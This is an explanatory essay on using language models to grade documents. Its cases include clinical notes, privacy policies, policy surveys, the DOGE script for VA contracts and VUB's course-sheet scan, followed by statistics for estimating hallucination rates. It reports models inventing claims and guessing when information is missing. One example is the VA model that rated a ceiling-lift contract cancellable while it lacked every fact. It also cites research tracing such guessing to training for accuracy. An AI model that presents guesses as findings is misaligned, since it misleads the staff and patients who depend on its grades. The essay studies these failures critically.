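*Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared films of 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with the case notes. Of 1,230 points that senior clinicians considered important for the patient's progress, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. One patient said that she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Omissions were about seven times as common as errors, which suggests that missing text is the larger problem for anyone who grades such notes. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% among the junior doctors who wrote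 the notes, so a model that ranked ward rounds by their notes would partly be ranking the doctors' note-taking. The doctors' experience made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

Smaller studies of other clinics have found similar problems. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) used recordings of 49 visits to US Veterans Affairs clinics and found that 31 notes accurately reflected the issues patients had raised and 21 accurately reflected the issues clinicians had raised.

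Software is easier to observe than people, because a researcher can run an app and record what it sends. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, did this for 2,611 Android apps from the Spanish Google Play store. Each app ran for two minutes untouched and three minutes under simulated taps while the team intercepted its traffic. A language model read the privacy policies and listed the types of personal data that each one declared. In tests on policies that experts had labelled, it had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. (F1 combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of the true items that it finds, and its maximum is 1.)

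Of the 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 491 (22.5%) sent at least one type of data that the model had not found in the policy. The share was 15.1% for popular commercial apps and 49.5% for apps from public bodies. Most of this data was technical, such as the phone model.

The model reads the policies well, but its readings still cannot show what the apps do. The 22.5% is only a rough measure of the gap, though. Some of the 491 policies may declare the data in a passage that the model misread, while some apps may send undeclared data only after the first five minutes. The result also depends heavily on which document the researchers use. Google Play requires developers to fill in a short privacy label for each app, and when Moran and colleagues compared those labels with the traffic, the share of apps with undeclared data was 7.1% for public bodies and 7.9% for commercial apps. These lower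 figures do not necessarily mean that the labels were more accurate, because that comparison covered fewer types of data.

Earlier studies also found mismatches, at rates that vary by method and type of software. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (2026) reports that a tool called PoliCheck compared 13,796 Android apps with their policies and found that up to 42.4% misrepresented or omitted some data flows. The review *SoK* (2026) counts 62 works on whether software matches its privacy policy. In one of them, on virtual-reality apps, about 70% of data flows were not properly disclosed.

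Newer models will remove some of the misreadings from such studies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or outperformed older specialised tools on almost every task with ten privacy policies. They were also much better at finding contradictions, such as a policy that denies collecting personal information and later mentions collecting email addresses. This helps a little with the gap between policy and practice, because two contradictory statements cannot both match the practice, but a consistent policy can still be false.

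### Policy web pages compared with national experts

Governments have a grading problem much like VUB's. The STIP Compass, a database run by the European Commission and the OECD, describes national science and innovation policies. Experts in each country fill in a survey about every policy initiative and choose codes for its instruments (such as grants or tax relief), target groups and themes. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the web pages the experts had cited and had it choose codes from the same lists. They compared its choices with the experts' for 845 initiatives in Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Spain and Türkiye.

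The headline agreement between the model and the experts is 84% for themes, 85% for instruments and 95% for target groups. An initiative counted as a match if the model and the experts had at least one code in common, which is a generous standard because both could choose several. The model assigned 2,336 instrument codes and the experts 1,281, so even if every expert code had a match, nearly half of the model's codes would have had none. For target groups, the model chose an average of between five and six codes per initiative from a list of 33, and the experts chose between four and five. If one side picked six codes at random and the other picked five, they would share at least one about two-thirds of the time.

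The figure also leaves out the initiatives with the weakest documents. The team excluded initiatives that had no web address or fewer than about 100 words of text, and their share ranged from 25% in Germany to 47% in Türkiye. Another 6% to 20% had enough text, but the model could not identify a policy instrument. An expert who knows a programme can fill in the survey even if the programme's website is poor.

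The free-text answers also differed. A second instance of GPT-4o compared the model's and the experts' descriptions of each initiative's objectives and found no overlap in about 36% of cases. The model tended to describe procedures from the web page, while the experts wrote about broader aims and context. The experts may have known things that the pages left out, but they may also have written less carefully or answered from habit. The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody observed the policies in operation. The experts' answers are also descriptions for an international audience, and may have a grounding gap of their own.

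Cole and colleagues also trained several models to reproduce GPT-4o's codes, and the best reached an F1 score of 98%. This shows that GPT-4o's codes follow a pattern other models can learn. It doesn't show that the codes are correct, because the models could have learned a consistent misreading of the pages just as well.

### When authors edit the text for the grader

In the cases so far, the documents didn't change in response to grading. Once authors know that a grade depends on the wording, they can change the wording without changing the practice it describes.

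In October 2025, administrators at Texas State University flagged 280 courses and told faculty to revise titles, descriptions and learning outcomes that the administrators did not consider neutral, The Texas Tribune reported that December. They discouraged words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing" and suggested renaming the course "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to "Race and Public Health in America". They also gave faculty a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant along with their course materials. The prompt contains instructions to find language that signals advocacy or ideological commitments and to write three versions without it.

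A lecturer could accept one of the three versions without changing their classes. We don't know whether anyone did, and some lecturers may have changed their teaching too. But if the university later used a language model to grade the catalogue for neutrality, that model would be grading text that another model had written to pass a neutrality check.

Officials at the Texas A&M University System traced the controversy behind their course audit to a class whose content did not match its catalogue description. The system's board then prohibited professors from teaching material that is not on the approved syllabus. The audit's AI tool searches syllabi and course descriptions, so it could find a syllabus that contradicts the catalogue, but not a lecture that departs from both. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in schools at Baylor University, told the Tribune that a syllabus may not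 show how an instructor chooses to treat a topic.

VUB's prompt leaves room for the same kind of editing. If a course allows AI, the model is supposed to check whether the guidelines are on Canvas and give a grade of Low risk if the sheet mentions Canvas. Adding one sentence could therefore move a sheet from Clear to Low. That might not be enough, because the prompt also calls for checks on take-home work, and the team's published example report gives Potential risk to a course with AI rules and heavily weighted papers. VUB's reports also recommended adding explicit rules to the sheets, so edits were partly what the university wanted, and they may explain some of the improvement in the second year's grades.

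Whether such edits help depends on who makes them. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 sheets, 500 did not mention AI, and 300 of those courses had rules. Suppose that in one case only those 300 lecturers add a sentence about their rules, and that in another case all 500 add it while nobody changes a course:

| | Sheets describing AI rules | Of these, courses that have them | Silent sheets | Highest possible accuracy |
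|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 400 | 360 (90%) | 500 | 74% |
| Only courses with rules add the sentence | 700 | 660 (94%) | 200 | 94% |
| All silent sheets add the sentence | 900 | 660 (73%) | 0 | 74% |

Honest edits nearly close the gap. If everyone adds the sentence, the ceiling stays at 74%, but the sheets become much less useful for finding courses without rules. Before the edits, 200 of the 320 courses without rules had sheets that didn't mention rules, so the university could have looked for them there. Afterwards, 240 of the 320 have sheets that describe rules. The number of Clear risk grades would fall in both cases, but it would fall further if everyone added the sentence.

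### Checking practice and limiting the claim

To learn how far the sheets differ from the courses, a university has to check how some courses assess students, and it can do this with a random sample from each grade. Sampling only the Clear risk courses would reveal false alarms but would miss a Low risk course whose lecturer has replaced the exam with a take-home paper. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen sheets that don't mention AI rules belong to courses that have them. The 95% interval from Wilson's formula would then run from 50% to 69%, or roughly 250 to 345 courses if there are 500 such sheets. This would show that a sheet without AI rules is a poor sign that the course has none, but it would not identify the other courses that have them.

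VUB's 1% check covered only the reports. The emails invited lecturers to contact the team, and their replies can correct individual grades. But the replies are a bad basis for estimating how many grades are wrong, because a lecturer with a wrong Clear risk grade has more reason to write than one with a wrong Low risk grade.

Interviews are cheaper than visits and can reach more courses, but lecturers may describe what they intend to do, or what they think the university wants to hear. An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking for the assignment instructions that students received and by putting the same questions to a few students. Medicine has a stricter method, which is to send trained actors posing as patients. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) used such actors to measure both the care and the accuracy of the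 notes at primary care practices in New Jersey, where 59 of 64 clinicians had volunteered to take part. A university would not normally send fake students to a course, but it could ask someone who did not write the sheet to attend the first class or look at the Canvas page.

The university can also improve the documents. Verbeken and colleagues recommend that lecturers complete sparse sheets more systematically. A required field for each assignment, where lecturers state whether students do it under supervision and where to find the AI rules, would fill many of the gaps. The answers could still be untrue, so the university would have to keep checking a sample.

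The easiest remedy is to claim only what the text shows. It is accurate to write "GPT-4o gave 60.3% of course sheets the grade Clear risk", but the scan could not establish that "60.3% of courses are at clear risk", because that is a claim about teaching and the model graded sheets. The emails could likewise have said, "We found no AI rules in your course sheet; if students get them elsewhere, please add them." A lecturer can check that statement in a minute, and it would have been fair to the 60 lecturers in the example who already had rules.

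## When the text is silent or only partly read

When a model finds no AI rules in a course sheet, the lecturer may never have written any down. The rules may also be in another document, such as the course's page on Canvas, or the sheet may contain them and the university's own script may have dropped them on the way to the model. The model cannot tell these cases apart, but each has a different remedy:

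| Where the AI rules are | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere in writing | Ask the lecturer |
| In another document | Add that document to the input |
| In the sheet, but the script dropped them | Fix the script and run the model again |

Giving the model more text helps if the rules are on Canvas or the script dropped them from the text. If nobody wrote the rules down, the extra text only adds material for guesses.

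### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In March 2025, software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used OpenAI models to grade the contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. The script graded contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly cancel them. More than 2,000 received that grade, according to ProPublica, which obtained the code and the contracts it flagged.

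The script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Most VUB course sheets would fit within that limit, but the first pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information. ProPublica notes that OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already signed a contract for. Even with an old model, a script can split a 100,000-character contract into ten parts, ask the same questions about each and record "not found" only if the model finds no answer in any of them.

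Each contract went through two requests to the model. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes their wording. The first request was for ten items, such as the contract number, the vendor and a description, and allowed the answer "Not found". The second was for the grade and repeated the same 10,000 characters of text. Its published parts gave the model no way to answer that the text was insufficient, since "N/A" was reserved for modifications of existing contracts.

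For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field and still graded it munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text calls them "critical safety devices". The prompt listed the maintenance of critical medical equipment among the services to keep, but the model lacked the facts it needed to apply that rule.

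The 10,000-character limit is the obvious cause, but it may not be the only one. The model also didn't find the contract's number, which is normally on the first page. The script may have extracted no readable text at all, which can happen with scanned pages. In either case, a simple check that sent any contract without a description to a person, instead of requesting a grade, would have caught the problem.

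The missing text could also contain reasons to cancel a contract. The prompt defined contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion as munchable, but the model flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that this kind of information is unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

Reading the full contracts would not have fixed everything. The prompt left "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultants" undefined, and it instructed the model to flag any service "multiple layers removed" from the care of veterans. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices on this basis, although it had correctly identified their purpose. It also flagged more than 500 contracts because the work was on a list of services that VA staff could supposedly take over. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that such a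 judgement requires knowledge of medical care, management and available staff. The contracts would contain little of that information.

### Staff review of the flagged contracts

Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review". Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, defended the method as a "commonsense precedent". He said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced them. He described the process in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) as a "deliberative, multi-level review" involving the career staff responsible for each contract.

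If the reviews worked that way, a wrong grade wasted some staff time, and the ceiling lifts were safe once somebody opened the contract. The evidence on how much time reviewers had is worrying, but much of it predates the tool. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) summarises a report by the VA's inspector general. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had 11 hours to review them, get them approved and report back. One person would have had about 38 seconds for each, although several offices shared the work. Some offices did not finish, and one director told the inspectors that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

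The inspector general also found that the reviews generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, as Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. But an official can follow those requirements and still end a contract that the hospital needs. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, but this does not prove that the tool's grades led to the cancellations. In a June 2025 letter published by the Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee, senators objected that the use of AI had cut out "meaningful input from VA career experts". None of these accounts establishes how closely staff read the contracts the tool flagged.

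### Default rules for missing information

When a text doesn't mention AI, VUB's prompt tells the model to rate it Clear risk if students could use AI unsupervised. The published parts of the VA prompt have no rule for missing information, so the model used its own and took the lack of any evidence of patient care as a sign of administrative work. VUB's approach is better here because staff can read, dispute and change a written default. VUB also assumed that written exams take place on campus, a default that favours the course.

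Defaults of this kind are common outside AI. A tax office can refuse a deduction for lack of a receipt without claiming that the taxpayer never spent the money. VUB can defend its rule in the same way if lecturers knew they had to put their AI rules in the sheet and can correct a wrong grade just by adding them. The rule is harder to defend when it is applied to lecturers who first learned of the requirement from the email.

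Whether a default is sensible also depends on the costs of being wrong. Let $q$ be the share of silent documents for which the suspected problem is real, $C_m$ the cost of missing a real problem and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging all the silent documents is cheaper than flagging none when $q\,C_m > (1-q)\,C_f$, which is the same as

$$q > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 courses whose sheets don't mention AI had no rules, so $q$ is 0.4. If missing such a course is four times as bad as sending a needless email, the threshold is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ and the university should flag all 100, even though 60 of the emails will be needless. If cancelling a contract the hospital needs is nine times as bad as keeping a useless one, the threshold is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, so the hospital should cancel contracts with missing information by default only if at least nine in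 ten of them are useless.

If, as Lavingia replied, a munchable grade leads only to a careful review, a false alarm wastes an hour of somebody's time rather than losing a ceiling lift, and a much lower threshold is reasonable. His defence therefore depends on how good the review was.

A default grade can be good policy, but it isn't evidence about the course, and readers may mistake it for a finding if the university reports it as something the scan observed. VUB's 2,824 Clear risk grades can include sheets that never mention AI along with sheets that ban it for unsupervised homework, where the text itself shows the problem. The pipeline stored both under one category, so separating them would require going back to the text of the reports. Verbeken and colleagues did tell the university's leadership that the result showed room for improvement rather than "widespread pedagogical failure",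 and they attributed the high share partly to the many courses that had not yet addressed AI in their sheets.

A better design has the model record whether the sheet permits AI, prohibits it or does not mention it, and how much of the mark comes from unsupervised work. A script then applies a default to sheets that do not mention AI and assigns the grade. The university can report how many Clear risk grades result from the default, and it can change the default later without running the model again.

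### Adding "cannot be determined"

The alternative to a default is abstention, where the model answers "cannot be determined from this document" instead of giving a grade. The rubric needs to define when to use this answer. For course sheets, the definition could be "the sheet does not state which work counts towards the mark". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes a looser sample prompt, which instructs the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. That may suit general knowledge questions, but staff can more easily check a list of required facts against a document. If the pipeline uses structured output, the permitted answers must include the new category, or the software will force the model to choose a grade.

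Abstention reduces coverage, which is the share of documents that receive a grade. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 sheets from the discussion of the grounding gap, 500 sheets did not mention AI, and the task was to say whether each course had AI rules:

| | Sheets graded | Correct | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every sheet | 1,000 | 740 | 74% | 100% |
| Abstain when the sheet does not mention AI | 500 | 440 | 88% | 50% |

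Accuracy rose to 88% because the model stopped answering the hardest half of the questions, not because it got better at reading. The ungraded half contains 200 of the 320 courses without AI rules, so a university that left those sheets aside would overlook most of the courses it wanted to find. Abstention is useful when somebody follows up on the ungraded courses. If all 500 lecturers answered a short question truthfully, the university would be right about 940 of the 1,000 courses.

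### Missing documents in loan applications

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks real corporate loan applications against the bank's lending rules. The prototype used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which first went through the 90 paragraphs of the lending policy and discarded any requirement that did not concern the content of an application, or for which the sample applications had no corresponding information. This left 36 rules that could reasonably be checked against an application.

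The model then checked each rule against 11 applications, which makes 396 checks:

| Verdict | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant, or rule not applicable | 290 | 73.2% |
| Policy exception (a permitted deviation that staff must document) | 41 | 10.4% |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 9.6% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6.3% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 0.5% |

The missing-information verdicts came mainly from references to other documents that the system could not open. The bank could resolve many of these verdicts by giving the system access to those documents. The share of such verdicts would probably have been higher if the model had not first discarded the rules that couldn't be checked from the applications.

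An empty field meant different things in two of the non-compliant verdicts. One application lacked a form on environmental and social risks. The bank's rules require the form in the application, so its absence was a violation. Another lacked an industry risk analysis, but the bank had not given the system the full set of documents. Voboril counts this verdict as accurate, and it is accurate for the text the model received, but "missing information" would have been a safer verdict on the loan itself.

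The system also failed to abstain when it should have. One application ended with a list of covenants (conditions that a borrower must meet) from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one. It did not flag the missing covenants, so it missed one of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about. It correctly marked 11. An expert examined only selected findings, so the study does not establish how many of the 290 compliant verdicts should have been "missing information".

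### How well models abstain

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) summarises two tests from 2025 in which models often answered when they should not have. When Yang and colleagues left necessary information out of prompts, the models assumed a value without saying so in 41.1% of cases. These incomplete prompts were also twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results when the model or wording changed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

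These figures are a poor guide to the error rate of a newer model with a well-defined rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 did use the missing-information verdict at Erste Bank. Still, the figures are a good reason to test whether a model uses that verdict before relying on it.

A test has to define what counts as abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tests separately whether a model detects a missing condition and whether it abstains. For the ceiling lifts, the model noted the lack of evidence but graded the contract anyway. The paper defines abstention broadly enough to include pointing out missing context, which makes sense for a chatbot whose user reads the whole answer. A spreadsheet of grades keeps only the label, so an institution should judge whether the model abstained by the label alone.

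*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unanswerable puzzles by deleting one example from each solvable puzzle, so that each can be compared with its answerable original. A university could easily do the same with 50 sheets that describe their assessment, by deleting the description and running the model on both versions. If the model still graded 12 of the 50 shortened sheets, it would have failed to abstain 24% of the time, with a 95% interval from 14% to 37%. If it abstained on 3 of the 50 intact sheets, it would have abstained needlessly 6% of the time.

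When most sheets describe their assessment, the 6% error rate can produce more mistakes than the 24% rate. If 300 of VUB's 4,684 sheets lacked a description, the model would grade about 72 of them (24%) with no basis and correctly abstain on the other 228. It would also abstain on about 263 (6%) of the 4,384 sheets that do describe their assessment. More than half of the 491 ungraded sheets would then contain the description, so staff should read them before writing to the lecturers.

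## What counts as a hallucination, and how its rate is estimated from a sample

Each report that VUB emailed to a teaching team contained a grade and several statements about the course. A statement is a hallucination if the course sheet does not support it, such as a claim that a group project counts for 40% of the mark when the sheet lists no group project. Verbeken and colleagues estimate that about 1% or fewer of their reports contained a hallucination. The reliability of that estimate depends on what the reviewers counted as a hallucination and how many reports they read.

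Verbeken and colleagues describe hallucinations as claims "not present in source documents". A better test is whether the source supports the claim, because a document can support a statement that it doesn't contain. For example, if a sheet lists a written exam worth 60% of the mark and a take-home paper worth 40%, a report could correctly state that the paper counts for less than half of the mark, although those words don't appear in the sheet.

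Suppose the university's experts have decided that this sheet deserves Potential risk. The model could then go wrong in several ways:

| Model output | Type of error |
|---|---|
| "The group project counts for 40% of the mark." | Hallucination |
| An accurate description of the sheet, then the grade Low risk | Wrong label |
| A description that leaves out the paper | Omission |
| "Since the sheet does not mention AI, the lecturer must allow it." | Unwarranted inference |
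| The grade "Moderate risk" | Category outside the rubric |

Hallucinations are hardest to distinguish from unwarranted inferences. The inference in the table starts from something true about the sheet, and a reader can see the step and reject it. If the report had contained only "The lecturer allows AI", it would have presented the same guess as a fact about the course, and a reviewer should count that as a hallucination. By this test, the Veterans Affairs model's remark about the ceiling-lift contract was an unwarranted inference, because it began with "assuming".

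### A right grade with an invented reason, and other hard cases

Suppose a sheet lists only a paper written at home, with no AI rules, and the report grades it "Clear risk" because "the podcast counts for 70% of the mark". The grade is right, but the model invented the reason. This report would count as correct in a comparison with expert labels, so the 87% agreement in VUB's pilot doesn't measure hallucinations. A reviewer who checks the report's statements should count the invented reason as an error. The lecturer would notice it and might not take the rest of the report seriously.

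A true statement can also be a hallucination. If the report states that the exam takes place on campus and the sheet gives no location, the statement is unsupported even if it is correct. This case is awkward at VUB because the prompt allowed the model to assume that exams take place on campus. The easiest solution is to word the statement as an assumption, "we assume that the exam takes place on campus", which a lecturer can correct. A report that repeats an outdated sheet contains no hallucination, because its error comes from the grounding gap.

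Whether a statement counts as a hallucination sometimes depends on which version of the document the reviewer reads. If the script dropped the AI rules from a sheet, "this sheet has no AI rules" is true of the text the model received but false of the web page. Reviewers need both versions, because a reviewer who sees only the web page would blame the model for a fault in the script.

Questions can contain hallucinations too. VUB's reports included questions for the lecturers to reflect on, and a question such as "How do you check the reading journals?" implies that the course has reading journals, when it may not have any. An institution should decide whether to count such cases, and write the decision down, before the review starts, or two reviewers will count different things.

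### Claims, answers and reports

The rate also depends on the unit. If a report makes $m$ claims and the model invents each one independently with probability $c$, the chance that the report contains at least one invented claim is

$$1 - (1-c)^m$$

If each report makes ten claims and 0.5% of claims are invented, then $1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$ of reports contain at least one invented claim. The same run therefore has a hallucination rate of 0.5% when counted by claim and about 5% when counted by report.

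The formula assumes that invented claims are spread evenly, but they often occur together in the same report. At ten claims each, VUB's 4,684 reports would contain 46,840 claims, of which 234 would be invented at a rate of 0.5%. About 229 reports would contain at least one invented claim if the model invented each independently, but only about 59 (1.3%) would if invented claims always came in groups of four.

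Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this kind of clustering when they tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a journalist's task. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and repeated each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so the test produced 40 answers instead of 45. One of the researchers checked every sentence of the answers.

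Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which adds citations to its answers. Answers with hallucinations contained an average of four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These averages imply about 36 hallucinations in the 12 answers.

The share of hallucinations is easy to confuse with the share of answers. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate and 14% as alarming, and concluded that 64% of the answers with hallucinations introduced inaccuracies or tangents. But there were 12 such answers, and 64% of 12 is not a whole number. The 64% is the share of hallucinations rated moderate or alarming, and the share of answers could be higher or lower.

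For VUB, the report is the most useful unit for counting hallucinations, because each teaching team receives one. A developer comparing two prompts might prefer to count claims, which give more data from the same number of reports. But if errors cluster within reports, ten claims from one report carry less information than ten claims from ten reports, so treating every claim as independent would make the interval around the estimated rate too narrow.

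### Why published rates are hard to compare

The newsroom rate of 30% and VUB's rate of 1% measure different things. Most of the newsroom errors were overinterpretations, such as describing an article as written for a general audience without any basis in the text, or presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. Some answers contained fabricated quotations, but invented names and numbers were not the main problem. A VUB reviewer who looked only for invented parts of a course would have passed many of these overinterpretations. The newsroom sample was also small. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 18% to 45% for 12 out of 40, which is probably too narrow because the formula treats answers to the same five questions as independent.

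Kamen used "hallucination" only for categories outside the rubric, which made up between 0.7% and 5.9% of the categories the ten models returned for the 8,660 texts. GPT-120B had the lowest rate, but its precision was only 47%, so more than half of the categories it returned were ones the experts had not chosen. Nearly all of its errors were valid categories attached to the wrong texts. Llama 3 8B returned about seven categories per text, so its rate of 5.4% of categories amounts to roughly 37 invalid categories for every 100 texts.

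Other tests have no source document at all. In closed-book tests, the model answers factual questions from memory, and a hallucination is a wrong answer given in place of an admission that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on such a test, SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

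The table allows several hallucination rates for the first model, depending on which questions are counted. It was wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it answered (26 of 48), and 33% of the questions it did not get right (26 of 78).

The table also illustrates an explanation that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 for why models guess. Most tests rank models by accuracy, which gives a guess some chance of earning a point and an admission of ignorance none, so developers who train for high scores produce models that guess. By accuracy, o4-mini beats the other model by 24 to 22. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 and the other model −4. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points and a right one earns one point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$. Under plain accuracy, $k$ is zero, so any guess is worthwhile.

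This account concerns how developers train and test models, but a prompt can create similar pressure. VUB required every report to refer to specific course content and avoid generic advice. This is a sensible safeguard for a 2,000-word sheet, but if a 200-word sheet barely mentions assessment, the model may have little to refer to and could invent something specific. Reviewers should therefore check reports on sparse sheets especially carefully.

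The four rates side by side:

| Source | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamen | Category not on the list | Categories returned | 0.7–5.9% |
| Hagar and colleagues | Unsupported statement, including overinterpretation | Answers | 30% |
| OpenAI | Wrong answer from memory | Questions | 26% and 75% |
| Verbeken and colleagues | Claim not in the course sheet | Reports | About 1% or lower |

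### OpenAI's estimates from ChatGPT conversations

Developers have also measured errors in what people actually ask. A chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 covers real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
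| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o's figures imply about eight claims per response, one of them wrong on average. If its errors were independent, about two-thirds of its responses would contain at least one. The chart's figure is lower, at 20.6%, because it includes only responses with a major error and probably also because errors tend to occur together in the same responses.

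The 12.9% figure does not apply to VUB's reports, even though VUB used GPT-4o. The test checked answers to ChatGPT users' questions, which can be about anything, against the facts. A course report only has to agree with a page of text in the model's input, which is an easier task.

A later OpenAI test used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real conversations, and an AI grading model with web access looked for errors. According to the website Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The earlier chart shows 4.5% and 4.8% for what appears to be the same model, so its rate per claim was about four times as high in the first test, while its rate per response was lower. The prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error must have differed between the tests,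 so it is safer to compare models within one test than across tests.

More recently, the hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, have reported performance on conversations that users flagged. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the company reported that this earlier model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations flagged for factual errors. The reduction in the title is 52.5% and applies to high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance.

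Flagged conversations can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but not how often errors occur in ordinary use. A reduction of 37.3% could mean a fall from 20% to 12.5% or from 2% to 1.25%. The selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each make an error in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. Among conversations chosen because the older model made an error, the older model's error rate is 100% and the newer model's is 10%, although neither is better. Running the older model again on the same conversations would give a fairer comparison, if its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

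### VUB's estimate of 1% or lower

A production sample avoids this kind of selection because staff draw outputs at random from the real grading run. They then check each one. VUB did this with about 1% of its 4,684 reports, which is only about 47.

Verbeken and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations the reviewers found in this sample. They also don't describe the reviewers' procedure, such as whether they compared every claim with the sheet or whether two people read the same report. The estimate cannot be a simple share of the sample, because even one hallucinated report out of 47 would give a higher rate, 2.1%. The reviewers probably found none, or found one and attributed it to chance.

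Suppose they found none. If a share $p$ of all reports contains a hallucination, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen reports are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. For 47 reports:

| True rate | Hallucinated reports in the whole scan | Chance that all 47 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 | 62% |
| 2% | 94 | 39% |
| 5% | 234 | 9% |
| 6.2% | 290 | 5% |

If 2% of reports contained invented claims, a sample with none would be unsurprising. At 5%, it would still happen about one time in eleven. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which here is 6.2%. VUB could therefore have sent out as many as 290 reports with invented claims and still had a one in twenty chance of finding none in its check.

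There is a shortcut for this bound. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the upper bound after $n$ reports with no hallucinations is about $3/n$. For 47 reports, this gives 6.4%, close to the exact 6.2%.

If the reviewers found one hallucinated report among the 47 they checked, the estimated rate is 2.1%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%. At the lower rate, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding one or more hallucinated reports in the sample, and at the upper rate, a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Across the whole scan, the interval corresponds to between 3 and about 530 hallucinated reports. The true rate may well have been below 1%, but a sample of 47 is too small to establish that.

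To put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the team would have needed 299 clean reports, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is below 0.05. If the reviewers find any hallucinations, the sample has to be larger:

| Hallucinated reports found | Reports needed for an upper bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

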